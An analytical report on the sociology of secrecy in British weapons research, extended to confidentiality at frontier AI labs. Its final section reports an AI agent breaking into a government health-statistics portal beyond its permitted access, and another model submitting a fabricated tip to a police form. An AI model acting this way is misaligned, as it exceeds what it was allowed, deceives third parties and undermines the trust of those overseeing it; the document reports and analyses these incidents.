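# Balmer and Rappert's sociology of secrecy and its use for understanding frontier AI labs

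## Two views of secrecy in science

The sociology of secrecy is the study of how people keep, share and reveal secrets, and how doing so affects knowledge and social life. Brian Balmer of University College London and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter have applied it to weapons research and security policy. They work in science and technology studies, the social and historical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. Their main question about secrecy is whether secret research is ordinary research that outsiders can't see, or whether secrecy changes the research itself. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also do much of their research confidentially, so the answer affects what outsiders can expect to learn from their publications.

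Secrecy as restriction is the view that secret research is ordinary research that fewer people are allowed to see. Balmer and Rappert both hold the view of secrecy as practice, in which keeping and telling secrets is an activity that shapes knowledge and relations between people.

Balmer came to the study of secrecy through archival work. He published a history of the British biological warfare programme in 2001 and used leftover sources for *Secrecy and Science* (Balmer, 2012), written when he was Reader in Science Policy Studies at University College London. The book contains six case studies, mostly of episodes in British biological weapons research. Much of the work it describes took place at Porton Down, the British government's chemical and biological warfare research site in Wiltshire, which opened in 1916 after Germany's first use of gas in the First World War. Scientists there developed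 and tested chemical weapons, added biological ones in the Second World War, and worked on defences against both. They also ran trials on human subjects, and the historian Ulf Schmidt asks in *Secret science* (2019) whether such trials were safe and ethical. Javed (2015), reviewing Schmidt's book when it first came out, described Porton Down as one of the most secretive research facilities in the world.

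Rappert is a professor of sociology who does most of his research among police, security officials and diplomats. According to the University of Exeter's *Professor Brian Rappert* page, that work led him to study silences and absences, such as concerns that go unsaid and grievances that never form. His books include *Controlling the Weapons of War* (2006), *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits* (2007), *The Dis-eases of Secrecy* (2018, with Chandré Gould) and *Performing Deception* (2022), which is about conjuring. He and Balmer have written together since at least 2007, when they published a chapter on what science and technology studies could offer people trying to control weapons of mass destruction. They published a chapter on ignorance and national secrets in 2015 and a book, *Absence in Science, Security and Policy*, in 2016.

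### Secrecy as restriction

Balmer opens and closes *Secrecy and Science* by denying that research done in secret is just open science moved "behind closed doors". Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy reviewing the book for *Isis*, was puzzled by this and asked who had ever claimed otherwise. Scholars of scientific secrecy disagree about how open "open" science is, but in his reading they all treat secret science as something different.

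Wellerstein is probably right about the theorists, but less obviously right about everyone else. In *States of Secrecy*, a survey of how historians have handled the subject, Vermeir and Margócsy (2012) complain that their colleagues too often treat secrecy simply as a way of protecting property for economic or military advantage. Officials who classify documents also need some version of secrecy as restriction to do their job. The view is better understood as a working assumption than as a school of thought, and in that role it has considerable merit.

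The usual starting point is the American sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. Merton called one of them "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Every finding builds on other people's work, so it belongs to the community. The discoverer keeps nothing but recognition, which comes only with publication. Secrecy, Merton wrote, "is the antithesis of this norm". His example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher whom scientists admire for his talent but fault for leaving important discoveries unpublished. On this view, secrecy is a failure to pass on knowledge that is already complete.

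Merton's norm of universalism supports the view of secrecy as restriction even more strongly, although Merton did not use it that way. The norm holds that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Merton pointed out that no Nuremberg decree can invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia. Presumably a security fence cannot either. A reaction rate measured correctly inside the fence is also correct outside it, and the fence changes only who can use the number. Vermeir and Margócsy mention that academic and military physicists sometimes discovered the same results separately during the cold war. This duplication wasted money, but one would expect it if secret and open physics were the same activity carried out by groups that could not share results.

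On this view, setting secrecy policy means weighing the benefits of publication against the harm it enables. *Security, Loyalty, and Science*, Gellhorn's early cold war study, sets out the advantages and disadvantages of secrecy in this way. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of physics Galison (2004) describes the procedure that the US Department of Defense later wrote down for its classifiers. The classifier asks whether the government owns or controls the information, whether it falls in a listed field such as cryptology, and whether its release could reasonably be expected to harm national security. Expected "damage" makes it Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. The classifier must also find out what other countries already know, estimate the "net national advantage" of secrecy, and set a time limit, normally under ten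 years. Any conscientious official would probably have to do something similar.

Restricting publication can also work. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on fission. Galison says the ban immediately affected German scientists, who spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water when graphite would have worked far better. If he is right, the ban handicapped a rival weapons programme for years.

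Commercial secrecy fits the same model, with profit in place of national security. Vermeir and Margócsy cite a survey in which the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their ongoing work with others fell from half in 1966 to 26% in 1998. Competition can explain this decline without a new theory of knowledge, since scientists with more competitors have more to lose by talking.

### Secrecy as practice

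Balmer draws the alternative view from older sociologists, especially Georg Simmel. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, Simmel (1906) observed that all relationships rest on people knowing something about each other, so withholding knowledge shapes a relationship as much as sharing it does. He wrote that secrecy secures "the possibility of a second world alongside of the obvious world", a line that Birchall (2016) takes as a motto in *Managing Secrecy*. Simmel thought this hidden world strongly affected the visible one.

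Vermeir and Margócsy give the example of George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist who told his secrets to Robert Boyle but kept them from other alchemists. An account of secrecy as restricted access would cover only who had the recipes. Simmel's approach also covers how sharing them marked a relationship of trust, class and patronage between the two men. Vermeir and Margócsy go further and suggest that in many cases the content of a secret is irrelevant to the study of secrecy. That seems too strong for weapons research, where it matters a good deal whether a secret file describes a nerve agent or a routine budget.

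Edward Shils, an American sociologist, wrote *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956) just after the McCarthy era, when American politicians hunted for communists in government. Shils agreed with Merton about science, which he thought could not exist without open exchange. He contributed to the view of secrecy as practice by observing how the society around a secret responds to it. *The American Way of Secrecy*, by Fukuyama, explains that Shils accepted that the Soviet threat was real, but argued that Americans were so used to conducting public affairs in public that the thought of hidden enemies especially shocked them. Shils also believed that much of the government's "secret" information was openly available and often not worth protecting. In the McCarthy years, for example, people reacted violently to the existence of secrets, largely regardless of their content.

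Galison contributes the term "antiepistemology", the study of "how knowledge can be covered and obscured". It is the reverse of epistemology, the study of how people obtain knowledge and make it secure. Galison's point is that hiding a technology requires a theory of how it works, because classifiers have to identify the features that make a weapon succeed before they can suppress them. His example is a method of separating uranium with electromagnets. Between 1946 and 1952, American officials released the basic physics, then some of the circuits, then the designs and performance of single units. By the end, the main thing left to hide was the label linking those units to the production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At every step, officials had to judge what a reader could work out from the released information.

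Such judgments go wrong because facts are connected, so people can learn from a gap among them. In *Peter Galison Interviewed by B. R. Cohen* (2013), Galison remarks that the Germans learned a lot from the absence of articles during the wartime ban on fission papers. According to Vermeir and Margócsy, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred in 1941 from the sudden American silence that an atomic bomb might be possible. The ban kept German physicists from using graphite, but attentive readers could also tell from it that the subject had become important.

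The last idea Balmer uses is co-production, which comes from more recent science and technology studies. It holds that people make knowledge and social order together, each shaping the other. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is classified the instant anyone writes it down. Galison imagines having a new idea about channelling X-rays inside a hydrogen bomb and writing it down. Without the right clearance, he would be breaking the law by possessing his own page. Congress had created a kind of knowledge together with a kind of person, the cleared scientist, and neither makes sense without the other. Cleared scientists later had their own classified journals, with their own peer review and rules of authorship.

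### Where the two views conflict

Someone who sees secrecy as restriction could accept much of this, including that secrets bind people together and that silence sometimes reveals the secret. They would still say that secrecy does not change the physics. The two views disagree about whether secrecy alters what insiders know, who decides that knowledge is dangerous, and whether disclosure undoes secrecy's effects.

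The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, is the standard case in discussions of what insiders know. The army's rule was that nobody should know more than their job required. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working towards an atomic weapon. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, had to persuade General Leslie Groves that technical progress required scientists to talk across their specialities, and he set up regular colloquia at Los Alamos so that they could. Most insiders therefore knew little about most of the project. The view of secrecy as restriction can easily account for this by including restrictions between insiders.

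The view that secrecy only keeps knowledge from outsiders has trouble explaining projects that should have been cancelled. Galison argues that the United States spent billions on secret ideas, among them an atomic-powered aeroplane and an X-ray laser, that rested on doomed assumptions and could not have survived open international review. If so, secrecy changed what insiders believed, because the people who would have corrected them never saw the work. His argument is counterfactual and he chose failed projects as his examples, while many bad ideas have also received large budgets in the open. But Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science, so a laboratory that cuts itself off from most sceptics loses part of its scientific method as well as its audience.

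On the view of secrecy as restriction, danger is a property of the information, and a competent official measures it. On the view of secrecy as practice, officials use their authority to decide what is dangerous, and things become "dangerous knowledge" partly because an official has treated them that way. The American figures for 2001 fit poorly with the idea of measurement. Galison counts 4,132 officials who could make original classification decisions, 999 of them up to Top Secret. There were 260,678 original decisions that year and 32,760,209 derivative ones, in which a document took on the classification of material it referred to. More than 99% of the year's classifications were therefore inherited. Arvin Quist, an Oak Ridge classifier whom the Department of Energy commissioned to study the whole system, found no principles underlying it and looked for some in trade secret law, using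 the recipe for Coca-Cola as a model.

Ideas of danger also change over time. In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, Galison traces how American secrecy spread over a century from troop positions and recruitment stations to an entire field of physics, and then to much of government and civil society. Scientists as well as officials shape secrecy. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (2021), a University of Minnesota dissertation on American biological weapons research, describes scientists who sometimes supported the secrecy system and sometimes subverted it. The threats changed too. A troopship's sailing date was worth hiding in 1917 and a method for enriching uranium was worth hiding in 1950, and it was an official's job to notice the difference. But changing threats explain the original decisions better than the 32 million inherited ones.

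On the view of secrecy as restriction, publication should let outsiders catch up. The Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, is a fair test of this. The US government released it days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and it sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. As predicted, the report spread knowledge. Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation, and American physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it for the first time what colleagues in other specialities had been doing.

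In Shapin's account, the release also fixed what people could safely know, "thus far and no further", so publishing some facts became a way of managing the rest. When physicists outside the project began writing about the bomb from public sources, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear secrets, found that censoring them would confirm that they had worked out real secrets, and that approving their work would seem to confirm its contents. It settled on "no comment". Birchall also questions whether exposure changes much politically by itself, citing Alasdair Roberts's view that people overestimated the effect the pictures from Abu Ghraib prison would have.

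Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey, also limited what readers could learn from the Smyth Report. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction, which Shapin borrows, they mostly learned that certain things were so, not how to do them. This gap would exist even without classification, so it is weaker evidence for secrecy as practice than the line American officials drew between public and secret information by publishing the report.

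## Balmer's evidence from British weapons research

Balmer's evidence for secrecy as practice comes mainly from declassified papers that British government officials wrote to one another while deciding what to hide, from whom and for how long. In *Secrecy and Science* he uses them to argue that secrecy is a "complex series of social arrangements", which people have to build and keep repairing. One chapter is about scientists who thought their work on biological weapons was ethical and wished the government would defend it more vigorously. The others deal mostly with civil servants, ministers and journalists. Wellerstein remarks that scientists appear less often than one might expect in such a book. This is a limitation, because the claim that secrecy changes science needs evidence about what scientists did and believed.

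Wellerstein's larger objection was that nobody holds the view Balmer attacks. But Balmer writes in his introduction that academic sociologists and historians often portray secret science as being much like open science, only hidden. Vermeir and Margócsy give him some support when they complain about historians who treat secrets as property.

That is only a partial answer. A historian can treat a secret as property and still think that hiding it distorts the research. Wellerstein also ends up close to Balmer, describing secrecy in the book as a "generative activity" that sometimes worked against the people who used it. It is more useful to ask what secrecy changed apart from access, and the answer varies a good deal from case to case.

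### The trawler Carella

Between 1948 and 1955, scientists from Porton Down ran five series of trials at sea to develop a biological bomb for use against people. Some took place in the Caribbean and the Bahamas, and others off Scotland. The second series, Operation Cauldron, took place in 1952 off the north-east coast of Lewis, in the Outer Hebrides. The scientists released clouds of bacteria upwind of a pontoon that held caged animals, then monitored the animals for disease aboard a converted warship, HMS Ben Lomond. Cauldron exposed about 3,500 guinea pigs and 84 monkeys, according to Duxbury (2023). A notice at Stornoway harbour warned fishermen to keep out of a danger area during "special trials" but did not explain the danger.

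smothpubs' blog post *More on 2012 anniversaries* (2012), which draws on the Admiralty's file, gives the most detailed chronology of what went wrong. On 15 September, the last day of the series, the agent under test was plague. At 19.01 the captain of the Ben Lomond saw a fishing trawler, the Carella, coming round the headland to the north. He reckoned that the cloud would take at least fifteen minutes to reach her, leaving ample time to turn her away, so at 19.02 he ordered the release. His crew signalled frantically, but the Carella held her course and crossed the danger area.

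The captain reported this to the Admiralty in a secret signal, and officials in London had to decide what to do about a crew who might have breathed in plague. At first they meant to take no action and keep quiet. The Minister of Supply, whose department oversaw the programme's administration, disclaimed any responsibility "beyond that of having manufactured and released the bacteria". Telling the crew would have been the obvious medical precaution, but any proper medical advice would have revealed that the doctors were looking for plague, and therefore what the Ben Lomond had been testing.

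Officials chose to watch the men without telling them. The Carella docked at Fleetwood on the morning of 17 September and then left for the fishing grounds off Iceland. The Admiralty persuaded her owners to report her movements, and obtained details of the crew on the pretext that the men might have seen "some secret material or weapons". The warship HMS Zambesi stood ready to give medical help and to stop the trawler from taking a sick man into a foreign port. A second warship, HMS Truelove, had orders to stay within 50 miles of the Carella's estimated position on the voyage home and listen to her radio signals. The Admiralty and the Ministry of Health agreed that the danger would end at 19.00 on 6 October, three weeks after the release. No illness was reported, and the ships stood down.

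Ten days later the Admiralty ordered everyone who held copies of the signals to burn them and send back certificates of destruction, but it kept one complete file. It also found that the captain had made an "error of judgment", which it apparently considered forgivable. For the next year's trials off Lewis, the officer in charge worked from a hut on a pontoon moored further out, with a clear view to the north.

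Balmer first wrote about the episode in a 2004 article on how an accident becomes an experiment. Nobody planned to expose the fishermen, but once officials decided to watch them covertly, the arrangements looked a lot like those on the pontoon. The subjects had been exposed to a known agent at a recorded time and did not know they were subjects. The observers had decided how long to watch and that a report of illness would count as a result. If officials had warned the crew, there would have been an accident followed by treatment. On Balmer's account, secrecy was a form of social order that made this way of producing knowledge possible, not just a means of hiding an experiment that would have existed anyway. Officials maintained it by creating further secrets, such as the cover story for the owners.

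Even if all of Balmer's facts are right, "experiment" is a loose term for what happened. Nobody measured whether the crew had inhaled anything, and there was no comparison group. The officials' purpose was arguably closer to emergency planning than to research, since Wellerstein says they planned to contact the crew and save their lives if anyone fell ill.

His broader claim still holds despite this objection. Doctors could have examined the crew at Fleetwood two days after the release, but because of the secrecy, the government's best evidence about a possible outbreak of plague was that the Carella had not radioed for help. When *The Observer* finally reported the incident in July 1985, it said that the crew had not been contaminated, according to NZPA-AP's *Trawler steamed through poisonous gas*, a news agency report of the story. But the watch on the Carella could show only that nobody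 aboard had reported being ill. Secrecy therefore affected what insiders knew as well as what outsiders knew, and in this case insiders knew less because of it.

The secrecy also limited what anyone could find out later. In 1994 the head of the Porton establishment gave Parliament a list of sea trials that included Cauldron and described its results in one bland sentence. Fuller accounts of the Carella appeared only in 2003, after the government had declassified the one file that the Admiralty kept. For decades, the crew were among the people least able to get this information, though they had the strongest reason to want it.

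### The patent for VX

In early January 1975 a newspaper reported that anyone could read the patent for VX, a nerve agent developed as a chemical weapon, in several British public libraries. Within ten days officials had withdrawn the copies, the government had announced a review of its declassification procedures, and a defence minister had told Parliament that the government had never patented VX. The minister's statement implied that nothing had happened, or at least nothing worrying. Balmer's (2006) *A secret formula, a rogue patent and public knowledge about nerve gas* uses declassified documents to trace how officials changed their position in the lead-up to that statement.

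The minister's reply is in the *Written Answers* (1975) for 14 January in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. An MP had asked about the decisions to register a patent for VX in 1962 and to lift the limits on its disclosure in 1973. The minister answered that the 1962 application covered "certain improvements" in the processes for making a group of compounds that included the V agents, the family to which VX belongs. The ministry had kept the application secret because some of the compounds had possible military uses. By 1973 much about the V agents was widely known, partly because governments had released information while working towards a ban on chemical weapons. The Western countries concerned had also agreed in 1971 to declassify the nature of VX. The ministry therefore saw no reason to keep the secrecy, and the application was public from February 1974.

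Each of these statements is reasonable on its own, but they also made the story much smaller. The newspaper had found the formula for a nerve gas on a library shelf, while the minister described a technical improvement to a process for making substances that chemists already knew about. In the same answers, the ministry explained that it had about 90 secret patent applications but no secret patents, because the state does not grant patents for classified inventions. Yet the minister also said that he was considering whether to reclassify information on the V agents. Hansard's *VX nerve gas* records that when another MP asked that day why VX had come off the secret list, William Rodgers, the minister responsible, replied that he had nothing to add to his earlier answer.

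Officials removed the patent from libraries, where any visitor could have used it as a recipe, but the ministry reassured Parliament by describing it as a minor piece of industrial chemistry. Balmer explains this apparent contradiction by describing secrecy as a "spatial-epistemic tool". He means that secrecy let people read one document differently in different places, which helped the government exercise power. The tool is spatial because it mattered where the patent was and who was around it, and epistemic because the readings differed over what someone could learn from the text.

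Balmer finds that people's readings differed on how much skill a reader would need beyond the text, how much of the secret had come out, and who might misuse it and how capable they were.

The disagreement about skill concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can pick up from a page. If the danger of VX lies entirely in the substance, a document that describes how to make it is dangerous wherever it goes, and leaving it in a library is reckless. But if making VX takes tacit knowledge, the same document gives most readers very little. How much skill is missing also depends on the reader, since an experienced chemist with a laboratory needs less help than a curious member of the public. Officials could therefore make the patent more or less dangerous by imagining a different reader. In his book, Balmer starts his account of the case by jokingly asking whether the four-page patent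 specification is more dangerous than Nesquik, the milkshake powder. His point is that a few sheets of paper do no harm until somebody with certain abilities and intentions uses them.

How much had come out depended on what people took the secret to be. If it was the identity of VX, Western governments had disclosed it in 1971 and the libraries had revealed nothing new. If it was a practical method of manufacture, the answer depended on how much the patent left out. If it was the fact that the British state had once filed such a patent, the newspaper had revealed all of it.

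Someone who views secrecy as restriction can reasonably reply that whether a given reader could have made VX with the help of the patent is a fact about chemistry and training. Officials may have estimated it badly, or adjusted the estimate for political reasons, but people also misjudge risks where nothing is secret. The Patents Act 1949 even specified what to estimate, since it required the Secretary of State to consider whether publishing an invention would be "prejudicial to the defence of the realm".

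This reply explains the publication of 1974 well, since much of the information was already public by then, but it explains January 1975 less well. The chemistry and the text were the same as eleven months earlier, but a newspaper had since told its readers where to find the patent. The publicity could plausibly have raised the risk by drawing attention to it, but in that case the danger depends partly on who is paying attention, as well as on the information itself.

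The VX case therefore supports a narrower point of Balmer's than the Carella case does. Secrecy affected which knowledge counted as dangerous, but not what chemists at Porton Down knew about nerve agents. It also gave the ministry an advantage in settling which knowledge was dangerous. MPs and journalists could do little to check an official estimate of how much skill the patent left out, because the people best placed to make that estimate worked inside the secret system.

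### Labels, publicity and missing weapons

Balmer's chapter on classification is, almost by definition, about access. During the Second World War, the highest grade of secrecy was "Top Secret" in the United States, which applied it liberally, and "Most Secret" in Britain, which applied it sparingly. This caused trouble when the two countries shared research on biological weapons, since each had to trust the other to protect its papers. Britain eventually gave way and adopted the American standard. Balmer is right that the labels were more than office procedure, because they also expressed how far the allies trusted one another. But relabelling a report does not change its findings. Any effect on the research would have come through who was allowed to read it, which the view of secrecy as restriction already covers.

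The 1968 dispute over opening up Porton Down is similar. Hostile press coverage and protests led officials to consider whether more openness or continued secrecy would serve them better with the public, and they settled on some of each. Balmer's chapter title fairly pairs transparency with public relations, since officials were choosing what to show in order to influence public opinion of the site. Their choices changed what the public knew about Porton Down, and perhaps left people with a more favourable impression than complete access would have given them. The episode is much weaker evidence that secrecy changed the science done there.

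In a separate article, *Keeping Nothing Secret* (2010), Balmer examines how Britain's lack of chemical weapons was kept secret. Britain gave up its offensive chemical weapons programme in 1956. In 1963 a Cabinet committee decided that the country should again be able to retaliate with chemical weapons, after new research findings, new intelligence, changes in strategic thinking and pressure from NATO. Britain then failed to acquire any. The public did not know that the country had a policy of being able to retaliate but no stockpile to do it with.

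When the information leaked, ministries argued fiercely over how much it mattered. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence exchanged letters about it in the summer of 1968, and by September Denis Healey, the Defence Secretary, was writing them himself. A former civil servant told Balmer that the difference in approach was like that between poker, where a player reveals nothing, and bridge, where a player hides a hand from opponents while sending subtle signals about it. *The British nerve agent debate*, a later thesis, also describes often stark divisions between defence officials and politicians from 1945 to 1976.

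Balmer concludes that nonexistent technology can be as troublesome for government secrecy as existing technology, and can affect government action just as much. He is persuasive, but his conclusion is compatible with the view of secrecy as restriction. "We have no chemical weapons" is information like any other, and a government that hopes to deter an attack has an ordinary reason to keep it from the enemy. The quarrel between the ministries is harder to fit into that view. They agreed on the facts about the stockpile but could not agree on what the secret was or whether anyone had given it away. As with VX, officials had to decide what the secret was before they could work out how to protect it.

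### Scientific doubt as an argument

The remaining case concerns the content of the science most directly. Scientists who advised the government on biological weapons first argued that research should continue because the weapons' effects were uncertain. Later, other scientific advisers cited the same uncertainty to argue that Britain should not develop such weapons.

Duxbury reads Balmer's evidence as an example of strategic ignorance, meaning that people can gain from not knowing or from saying they don't know. By admitting doubts about how destructive the weapons could be, the advisers helped win money for more research. Duxbury finds the same pattern in reports on Operation Harness, the sea trials of 1948 and 1949. The results were weak, and some were failures, but the scientists presented the trials as useful and as a reason to hold more. This helped persuade the government to pay for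 the later series, including Cauldron.

If doubt about the results kept the programme going, it affected which experiments took place and therefore what Porton Down's scientists learned. It is less clear that secrecy was responsible. Researchers who publish everything also ask for more research, and funders often agree. Secrecy could have made the argument easier to win by keeping out experts who might have said the trials were not worth repeating, much as Galison suggests happened with the atomic-powered aeroplane. Testing this would require comparing the programme with an open one that had equally poor results, to see which lost its funding sooner. But the advisers who later turned the uncertainty into an argument against the weapons worked inside the same secret system, so secrecy had not excluded every sceptic.

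## What confidentiality does at frontier AI labs

AI research was open before parts of it became confidential, so sociologists could interview people while they were still deciding what to hide. AI scientists customarily published papers at conferences and put their code and finished models online. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, uses 42 interviews to study early attempts to restrict this sharing because of its risks. It builds on the work of the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who studied how rules about access shaped the Human Genome Project. No published study seems to apply Balmer's work to AI labs, so the comparisons with British weapons research below are this report's own.

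### What labs withhold, and why

A lab can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Labs also withhold some of their safety research and many details of how they train their models. They use models internally, a practice called internal deployment, and never offer some of those models to the public. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

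Competition is the simplest reason for confidentiality. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that favours more oversight, concedes that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to give rivals the same tool. Theft is another concern. The cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion in 2025, so stealing one could be much cheaper than building one. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. The remaining reason is misuse, since a model that can find weaknesses in software could help whoever gets hold of it, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* suggests that delaying a release could also give defenders time to repair their systems.

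These are good reasons, and they all fit the view of secrecy as restriction. They also tend to support the same action. Holding back a powerful model protects a lab's lead, makes theft harder and prevents misuse, so outsiders usually can't tell which reason mattered most. The people who made the decision may not be sure either, as happened in the first well-known case.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

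In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code, saying that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. In May it said it would release larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one.

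A senior member of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that many people in the company had tried GPT-2 and were "pretty confused, including us" about whether to worry. He had used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected later models to carry greater risks and wanted the field to get used to holding things back before it mattered. Its staff had also seen Google researchers list writing realistic long articles among the "exciting" uses of a similar model, and they wanted to be the first to frame the subject.

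As with the VX patent, the people who controlled access based their decision on more than an estimate of the danger. OpenAI was much more open about this than the British ministry. In its announcement, OpenAI called the policy an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the policy was right, while the minister in 1975 presented his department's decisions as routine.

The two cases also differ in how much skill a user needed. How dangerous the VX patent was depended on the reader's tacit knowledge. Such knowledge matters less for a downloaded model, because much of the skill is already in the weights. It remained uncertain whether many people wanted to produce fake text with GPT-2, and whether it would do much harm if they did.

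Outside researchers could have helped answer those questions, and many thought they were well placed to. But OpenAI put containing the model ahead of giving them access, and many objected. For a while this gave the company an advantage in settling how dangerous its model was, much like the ministry's advantage over MPs. The advantage did not last, because the methods behind GPT-2 were public and many groups could afford to train it. An undergraduate soon reproduced the model, and OpenAI released the full version in November 2019.

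Shevlane also makes an argument that complicates Merton's case for openness. AI scientists who publish everything can say that their work now belongs to the literature and remain ignorant of how people use it. A lab that controls access has to decide who may use its model and for what. Confidentiality can therefore make a lab more answerable for the consequences of its research, at least if someone is able to question it.

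In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations were to use it to secure their software. This case fits Balmer's idea of a "spatial-epistemic tool" better than GPT-2 does, since the same model counted as protection inside those organisations and as a threat elsewhere. Someone who sees secrecy as restriction can reply that the difference is real, because a company would use the model to repair its own software and a thief would use it to break in.

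There is independent evidence about Mythos that nobody had about VX in 1975. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic had not invented the danger, although a reader who took its announcement to cover every part of hacking would have believed more than the evidence supported. Epoch had only public evidence to work from, and much of it came from Anthropic, whose claim it was checking.

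On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It therefore lifted the restriction in response to a technical change, unlike the officials who changed their minds about the VX patent, although Anthropic also judged whether the change was large enough.

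OpenAI made similar judgments about its Astra model later that year. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had just concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The companies were judging different models, so they didn't necessarily disagree about any fact, but each had chosen its own threshold, run its own tests and decided what a result required. In September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "critical" level and that it would release the model broadly anyway, at first reserving the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Later that month it scrapped the release of a newer version, explaining that the model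 fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026).

The "trusted tester", like the cleared nuclear scientist, is an example of co-production. Vermeir and Margócsy propose that secrecy generally arranges people into a hierarchy in this way, in both business and government.

A company can also gain from calling its product dangerous, because the word suggests power. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies published warnings in the same two weeks that they released their strongest models yet and filed to go public. The timing proves little about motive, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business, but it is a reason not to let the seller alone judge how dangerous the product is. Balmer's claim about dangerous knowledge applies to AI labs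 in the narrow form that the VX case supports, which is that the people who hold a secret have an advantage in deciding how dangerous it is but can't make the danger whatever they like.

### Who hears about an accident

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself. This one was an unreleased model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI said the model had seen no personal health records.

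Australia complained that OpenAI had waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more exact chronology, based largely on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency's e-mail address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

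OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the Australian government. For up to 54 of those days, the company's records showed the breach, but apparently nobody had noticed it. For at least the last 29, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the government. Only this later period resembles the case of the Carella. The captain of the Ben Lomond, the warship used for the plague trial, reported the trawler's exposure to London, and officials then decided not to tell her crew.

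OpenAI's reasons were probably different from the Admiralty's. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI delayed disclosure while it worked out what had happened, a more forgivable motive than protecting a weapons programme. But the agency confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, so the delay had presumably left the portal open to the same attack all summer. The Australian government was also managing the news, since its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

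The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that was trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

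The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It is unclear when Anthropic found the tip, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came after it knew, as one can for the Medicare breach. The day before Anthropic notified the police, its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would have reported any breach there "within a matter of days or sooner". Only Anthropic can provide the date needed to check whether it met that standard in Philadelphia.

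Anthropic published an account of this and similar incidents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It left out the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked not to be named. The people affected by these accidents thus had some say in what the public learned, unlike the Carella's crew, who didn't know there was anything to discuss.

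Neither AI case shows a company deciding to hide an accident permanently, but the sample is biased, because any accident that a company hid successfully would be missing from the list. The cases do show that a single figure for the delay can combine very different failures. Better monitoring would have shortened OpenAI's 54 days, while the other 29 days called for a decision to report the accident.

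### What insiders know

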